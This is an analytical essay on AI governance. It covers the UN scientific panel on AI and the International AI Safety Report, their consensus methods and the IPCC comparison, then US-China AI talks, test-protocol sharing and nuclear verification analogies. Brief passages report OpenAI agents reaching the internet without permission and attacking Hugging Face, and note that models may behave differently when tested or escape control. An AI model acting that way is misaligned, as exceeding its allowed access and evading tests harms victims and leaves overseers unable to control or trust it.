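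Both bodies have also commented on the AI race. Bengio presented the first full Safety Report in February 2025, shortly after DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable model. He warned then that the rush to build more powerful AI could be harmful, according to Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025). The UN panel, which included American and Chinese scientists, approved a sentence saying that coordinated action on shared standards could help avoid "the race to the bottom arising from pure competition between corporations and countries". This is a judgement about incentives, and the panel's sentence does not measure how much the race has reduced safety.

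### How they record disagreement

The Safety Report describes competing expert views and lets government nominees dissent from the text. Ireland's representative did so in 2024, calling the tone of the interim version "excessively negative". Readers could see the objection, and the chair kept the text as he wanted it.

The UN panel instead seeks wording that most of its members can accept. It calls the result a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. At a United Nations briefing, Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested claims needed the most evidence and negotiation. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) also reports that the panel was deliberately cautious.

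Ressa's description is only partly right, because strict consensus removes contested claims of every kind, including reassuring ones. If half the members thought loss of control was very unlikely, their view would be as hard to include as the view that it was very likely. The published text is therefore closer to the middle of the panel's opinions than to a minimum level of concern, and doesn't show how widely those opinions vary.

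Britain had asked the members to agree on a procedure for handling differences of opinion and to publish it. The disclaimer in the panel's report gives broad consensus as the standard, but not how many objections would keep a finding out.

### American opposition and Chinese support

The UN General Assembly records that it created the panel without a vote. The United States was willing to object at that meeting, where it cast the only vote against another resolution, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

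The American position had hardened by 12 February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members. The United States asked for a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. America's European allies supported the panel, as Newsday reported, and so did China.

The American delegate called the AI panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should not try to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century. The Inquirer reports that the United States also objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. The United States also refused to cede authority over AI to bodies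 that authoritarian governments might influence.

The panel can hardly be called a regulator, because its mandate does not allow it to recommend policies. But an agreed description of a danger can lead to rules, and the country with the most advanced industry has the most to lose from them. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, compared with 15% for China.

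China asked the panel to make "capacity-building" a core issue, which means helping less developed countries acquire their own AI skills and equipment. This suits China, since it is behind the United States in AI and can offer poorer countries its open-weight models. Each government's argument may be sincere even though it suits that government, but neither is good evidence about how dangerous AI is.

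Chinese state media reported the panel's warnings. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio as saying that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This shows that the findings were politically acceptable in Beijing, but not that the government will act on them.

The Safety Report also lost American support with its 2026 edition, which China, Britain and the EU backed. American scientists still contribute to both bodies, so rivalry has not stopped experts from writing a common analysis. But it has made the government with the most influence over frontier developers less likely to accept the result.

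### The comparison with climate science

Many people compare the UN panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has summarised climate research for governments for more than 30 years. Scientists write its long reports, which are based mainly on peer-reviewed studies. Representatives of 195 governments then approve a short summary for policymakers line by line. A government that has approved every sentence cannot easily dispute the science later. Many governments have used the findings in their policies.

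Requiring every government to approve each sentence slows a report and makes its conclusions less sharp. Suppose each of 195 governments independently had a 99% chance of accepting a sentence as the scientists drafted it. The chance that all would accept it is only about 14%, so most sentences would need negotiation. Real governments often object for the same reasons, which raises the odds of unanimous acceptance, but an IPCC cycle still takes five to seven years. Critics have also accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic to reach political compromises.

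Bengio said at the launch that the panel had avoided this model on the advice of people who had seen the "political wrangling" over IPCC summaries. Its members agree on the scientific text among themselves, and governments discuss policy separately at the yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. A reporter at the briefing objected that the IPCC had also started by only describing the science, and that this had not worked. Bengio replied that scientists can campaign for policies outside the panel, but the reporter's point still stands because agreement on a danger does not make governments act on it.

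AI also differs from climate change in ways that make an IPCC for AI harder to run:

- Evidence: the IPCC can use peer-reviewed research and data from its member states. In AI, private companies made 91% of the notable models of 2025, and they keep much of the best evidence to themselves.
- Speed: according to one study that the panel cites, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, the length would grow about 380-fold during a five-year report cycle.
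- National strategy: climate findings also affect national interests, but a finding about how well a model breaks into networks is itself useful to an army or a spy agency. The UN panel may not study military AI at all, although hacking and biological weapons have both civilian and military sides.

Pouget and colleagues also considered the model of the UN's committee on radiation, whose member governments supply data and review drafts but do not approve them. They thought this model would work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee has only 31 member countries.

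### The proposal for two tracks

Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single institution could work quickly, analyze the technology in depth and be acceptable to every government, so they proposed two reports. The UN would run a slow, broad process in which governments helped write the text, as in the IPCC. A separate group of independent scientists would write a report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year, with little input from governments. The UN could use the scientists' findings, and the scientists would not have to wait for diplomats to agree.

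Two reports now exist, one broad and one narrow, as the paper recommended. But the UN chose a panel led by scientists, which publishes every year without governments approving its text. Pouget and colleagues had warned that such a panel could dilute the discussion of risk without gaining the legitimacy that government involvement brings. They were partly right. The panel's report covers loss of control alongside farming, schools, languages and jobs, and the American government rejected the panel before it had written anything. However, the panel's warning about loss of control is as strong as the Safety Report's. Line-by-line approval might not have won over the United States, and it would have let every government try to weaken the text.

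The narrower report was also supposed to get a permanent host, and the paper suggested the network of AI institutes, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) or the International Science Council, an association of scientific bodies. None of them had taken over by the 2026 edition, which still depended on Britain. A change in the British government or its budget could therefore end the report.

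The two bodies have coordinated mostly through Bengio, who leads or co-leads both. Pouget and colleagues suggested that the two bodies share some experts, which lets each build on the other's work. But agreement between their reports is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had led them.

### The limits of published evidence

The most serious objection to both bodies is that they can only summarise what developers choose to disclose. The UN panel largely accepts this, writing that government experts mostly receive the test data developers decide to share, and that assurance of safety therefore depends largely on developers' goodwill.

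The attack on Hugging Face shows what such a panel can miss. The panel's report uses data up to May 2026. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, but the company did not disclose this until August. When the panel published its warning that agents might break their instructions, one of the best examples was still in OpenAI's unpublished records.

The panel's account of Claude Mythos Preview has a similar weakness. It repeats several of Anthropic's most striking results but leaves out AISI's attack simulations and the disappointing results from curl's maintainers. Both would have helped readers judge how large the advance was.

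By summarising and comparing many developers' documents, the panel could still point out that companies set their own risk thresholds and that nobody checks them against a common standard. It can also include university research and tests by government institutes. But collecting more documents does not correct a bias they all share. If every developer publishes only its better results, their average will also be too favourable.

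Secrecy also keeps government evidence out of panel reports. The Safety Report's secretariat worked inside an institute that tests unreleased models, yet in 2024 the report could use only published sources. Pouget and colleagues suggested trusted intermediaries that would collect data from companies, remove names and commercial secrets, and pass on the rest. Reporting requirements and some legal protection could encourage companies to supply accurate data. Without such a system, a panel cannot fill the gaps it finds in the evidence.

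Writing quickly can also make a report less reliable. Ressa said that the panel wrote its report in about a month and a half. One passage in the report puts the share of 2018 jobs that were new since 1945 at over 60%, while another gives roughly 60% since 1940. The inconsistency does not affect the findings on catastrophic risk, but it suggests that the members had little time to check their work. They will have longer for the next annual report, which is scheduled for May 2027 according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

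### National and professional bias

Scientists also have loyalties, even when they serve as individuals. Ukraine abstained from the February vote, citing a potential conflict of interest. It said the Russian member had close links to Russian institutions and a role in managing a leading state-owned bank. Even a member who follows every disclosure rule may return to a country whose government controls research money and careers.

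The mix of nationalities limits how far any one country can bias the panel's findings. Together the United States and China have 90% of the computing power in the largest clusters but only four of the panel's 40 seats. Ressa said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part of the work, and that scientists from every region had reached the same conclusions from the same evidence. Her account is encouraging but weak evidence, because she has an interest in the panel's success and outsiders cannot see what members argued about.

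Biases that members share are harder to correct. AI researchers from rival countries may all overestimate how fast their field will advance, or all underestimate dangers that other professions would notice. The panel reduces this problem by including economists, doctors, physicists and a philosopher. Its leaders still have strong views. Bengio has campaigned for years about the dangers of advanced AI, and Ressa about disinformation. Bengio told reporters that he and Ressa are active in policy discussions outside the panel.

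Panel members' commitments do not make the findings wrong, and a chair with no opinion on AI risk would probably know little about it. But the panel could make its members' influence easier to judge by collecting an anonymous estimate of the main risks from each member before they negotiate the text, then publishing the range. Governments could then see whether a cautious sentence reflects agreement or a compromise between people who disagree widely.

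## Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese scientists on the UN panel agreed on a description of AI's dangers, but they worked only from published evidence. Their governments can also exchange unpublished information, such as how they test models and what has gone wrong. In autumn 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a framework for such exchanges, while both countries continued to compete for the lead in AI.

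### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments held their first dedicated talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. American officials complained that China misused AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on technology. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that the governments planned further meetings. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

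Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to Fudan University (2026), the visit helped make discussion of AI more practical in the two countries' talks on strategy. Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. In the American version, they would "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", meaning "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese version was nearly identical but used "AI". The White House also claimed, in the text reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's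 *US-China AI hotline?* The disagreement is minor, but outsiders should be careful about relying on one government's account of what both agreed.

China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who lead the two countries' trade talks, would also lead the AI dialogue. They had held a first session during trade talks from 20 to 23 September and would hold the next by the end of November.

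### The plan to exchange testing practices

In early October, the United States was preparing a proposal for emergency notifications, Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. Bessent described a broader plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that their interests "will not always coincide".

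This plan goes further than the September statements, which promised an exchange of views and a channel for incidents but did not mention testing. It could also fill a gap, because China does not belong to the network in which other countries' AI institutes compare their methods. But World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想* points out that Bessent made no commitment to limit AI development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi said the countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump said at least minimal safeguards would be good. When a reporter asked what those would be, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským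 protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

The next day, Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Xi's published remark supports human control in general but does not mention military operations. Bessent's account is therefore good evidence that the leaders discussed the subject, but weaker evidence that China accepted a particular rule.

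### What counts as an incident, and who answers

Neither government has publicly defined an "incident". Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026) gives the closest description, reporting that earlier talks concerned incidents serious enough to affect national security. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term would cover a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash, and who would answer the channel on each side. Bessent and He Lifeng lead the dialogue, but neither government has named the people who will run the channel.

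The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in the same article, says it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it had not attacked deliberately if AI agents from its country broke into the other's sensitive infrastructure.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it could be to explain an AI attack to another government quickly. OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were responsible until a week after their last meaningful attack on the company. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, American officials might have had nothing reliable to tell Beijing for days. A channel between the two governments could still help, because China could ask for an explanation before retaliating. But the governments would need a rule on whether to report a suspicion or wait until they have confirmed the cause.

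Rivalry also gives each side reasons to withhold reports from the channel or send false ones. Reporting an accident reveals a weakness that the other side could exploit or publicise, and a government that planned an attack could call it an accident. Bucknall and colleagues recommend that countries agree on which types and sizes of incident to report, what information to share and with whom. Such rules would make silence and false reports easier to recognise, although they would not prevent them.

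Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent has suggested the talks could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside government control. These subjects should be easier than others because neither government gains if, for example, a terrorist group obtains such a weapon.

### Rivalry in the same weeks

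On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips to stop Chinese companies from using them through data centres in other countries. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company is based in the United States. The rule took effect on the day the leaders met. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

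The United States restricts chip sales to China but still allows some. Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip, under licence. Trump suggested that they might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist.

The governments also disagree about who should make the rules. At the summit Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. China wants the UN to have a central role.

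Neither leader has offered to slow AI development. Shortly before his talks with Xi in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." Xi's own statements and requests are consistent with Trump's claim. According to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi*, Xi described healthy competition as "a race of catching up with one another", and China wanted looser chip controls, which would speed up its AI development. Xi has called for human control of AI, but this does not commit China to a slower pace.

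Trade disputes can easily spread to the safety talks, because Bessent and He Lifeng are responsible for both. The economist Guo Shan told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety. In her view, Chinese officials saw a fight within the American government and did not know whom they could talk to. The leaders expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

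### Which safety work rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues examined whether the United States and China could work together on technical safety without harming their own security. They distinguish coordination, in which countries pursue the same goal separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. They then consider four dangers:

- General progress: safety research may make AI more capable everywhere. Training models on people's judgements of their answers, for example, made the models both safer and more useful.
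- Help for the rival: one country may learn more from the work than the other and catch up.
- Exposure of secrets: a joint study of AI attacks on power grids could reveal how each country protects its grid.
- Sabotage: a partner could hide a backdoor in shared software or misuse shared computers.

They consider these dangers in four areas of research. Verification means checking a specific claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as rules for reporting incidents. Infrastructure is the equipment and software researchers use, and evaluation covers methods for testing models.

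| Area | General progress | Help for the rival | Exposure of secrets | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely for most methods | Avoidable if both sides already know what the claim concerns | Possible, especially if inspectors enter data centres | Possible if a backdoor lets one side fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely | Minimal if both sides already have the knowledge | Avoidable on most subjects | No direct opportunity, but a country can push for rules that favour it |
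| Infrastructure | Possible, though perhaps small | Limited, because both sides can use it and observe it | Depends on whether it builds on national systems | Considerable |
| Evaluation | Unlikely, except indirectly | Possible if testers share ways to draw out a model's abilities | High for hacking, low for false or biased answers | Low for shared questions, higher for joint tests |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluation, but they do not advise governments to avoid the other two. In evaluation, for example, sharing a set of questions that tests models for false answers is much less risky than jointly testing their hacking ability.

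Joint testing is riskier because each side may need access to the other's models and testing systems, and could copy or tamper with them. It could also reveal the techniques testers use to get the best performance from a model. For example, asking early language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. If American testers showed Chinese testers a similar technique for testing a model's hacking ability, they would also be helping to make Chinese models better at hacking.

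The analysis compares dangers but does not estimate how useful each kind of cooperation would be. Protocols score well partly because they contain knowledge that both sides already have, so each side may learn little from exchanging them. Countries can also turn writing a protocol into a political contest. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and a government with secret intelligence about its rival might reasonably reach different ones.

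### Sharing a protocol but not the results

Bessent's phrase "best practices for evaluating and testing" could mean a general procedure or a detailed method for drawing out a model's abilities. The general procedure would be much safer to share, and it could still improve both countries' analysis.

Suppose an American and a Chinese developer each have a model that can take over a certain kind of computer network in 5% of attempts. If each developer tests its own model ten times, each has a 60% chance of seeing no successful attack and wrongly concluding that the model cannot do it. If the two governments agree to require at least 100 attempts, each developer's chance of missing the ability falls to 0.6%.

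The protocol could also require developers to switch off the model's outer safeguards, isolate the test network, record every attempt to leave it, and count partial successes. Each country would use its own test network and keep its tasks, techniques and results secret. Neither would learn how good the other's models were, so the exchange would not reveal that the two were nearly level. In some race models, knowing this makes companies take more risks.

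Neither government could tell whether the other had followed the protocol. A government that did follow it would still learn more about its own models. But if one country wanted proof that the other had complied before it delayed a release, the two would need a way to verify the tests. They could start by verifying a narrow claim, such as that a developer made 100 attempts on the model it later released, without disclosing how many succeeded.

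### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear tests. In a 1974 treaty, they agreed to limit each underground explosion to the equivalent of 150,000 tons of TNT. The treaty did not take effect for years, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough from abroad.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Soviet scientists went to Nevada in August, and American scientists went to Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, in September. The Americans preferred to put a cable in a hole near the bomb and calculate the explosion's power from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The scientists also compared the results with measurements of ground vibrations.

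Each side had to admit its rival's experts and equipment to a secret site and share information about the rock and some earlier explosions. Neither had to reveal how its bomb worked. The treaty took effect in 1990 with new verification rules. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping arms control progress.

An AI test would be harder to verify in this way. The power of an explosion is a single physical quantity, while a model's danger has no agreed unit and depends on the task, the tools and how hard the testers try. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, and its developer can change it afterwards. A visitor who copied a model's parameters would have the model, a risk that does not arise from watching a bomb explode. Private companies own the leading American models, so the government would need their cooperation or a law requiring it.

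The computing power used to train a model is a closer equivalent, because inspectors could in principle measure it without seeing the model. But it is only a rough guide to danger, and methods for verifying it are at an early stage. Inspections could also reveal details of a data centre's security. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed observation flights over their territory but limited the resolution of the sensors. Inspectors could likewise use equipment that measures only what the governments have agreed to reveal.

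### The case for keeping a lead

In June 2026, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). If advanced AI gives one country lasting military and economic superiority, the loser may have little influence over how anyone uses the technology, including how safely.

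A lead can also give a developer time to be cautious. In May 2026 CAISI estimated that a leading Chinese model was about eight months behind the frontier. An American developer with that lead could spend three extra months on tests and still be first, but not if its rival were only two weeks behind. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent also said that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

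On this view, exchanging testing methods puts the country with the better ones at a disadvantage, because it gives away more than it receives. The US government accuses Chinese companies of copying American models on a large scale by training on their answers, so it has reason to worry about how a partner would use American testing methods. A promise to slow down would be even worse for a country that kept it if the other did not.

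A lead in AI may make limited talks easier. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, said that Trump's confidence in the US lead gave him more room to approve the discussions, The Straits Times reported. But Chan thought an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

A lead in AI development makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of that time for safety work, and a government that treats every delay as an advantage for China will never do so.

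### The case against racing

A country could win the AI race and still suffer a catastrophe caused by AI. An engineered pathogen would cross borders, and an AI system that escaped human control could first attack the country that built it. Each government therefore has a selfish reason to care about the safety of its rival's AI. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs in the early 1960s for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. It shared them because an accidental Soviet explosion could have started a war, and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

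Racing may also bring less advantage than either side expects, because countries, like companies, can all cut their testing and end up no further ahead of each other. Trying to hold a rival back can encourage it to become independent. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200 chips as China tried to develop its own, though he thought China was probably many years behind.

China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said that cooperation might not solve every challenge, but that none could be solved without it. This argument serves China's interests, since China is behind and wants fewer restrictions, but that does not make it wrong. It is a much stronger argument for slowing down together than for slowing down alone, because a country that paused by itself would still face the danger from its rival's models.

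Both sides could accept an exchange of general test protocols, because each would lose little even if the other were dishonest. They disagree about larger steps mainly because they differ on how bad losing the race would be compared with a catastrophe. Suppose an American official thinks that racing reduces the chance of losing to China by ten percentage points, and that losing would be a tenth as bad as a catastrophe. Racing is then worthwhile only if it adds less than one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. The two governments have no agreed estimate of how much racing adds to that chance, so each can choose an estimate that supports the policy it already prefers.
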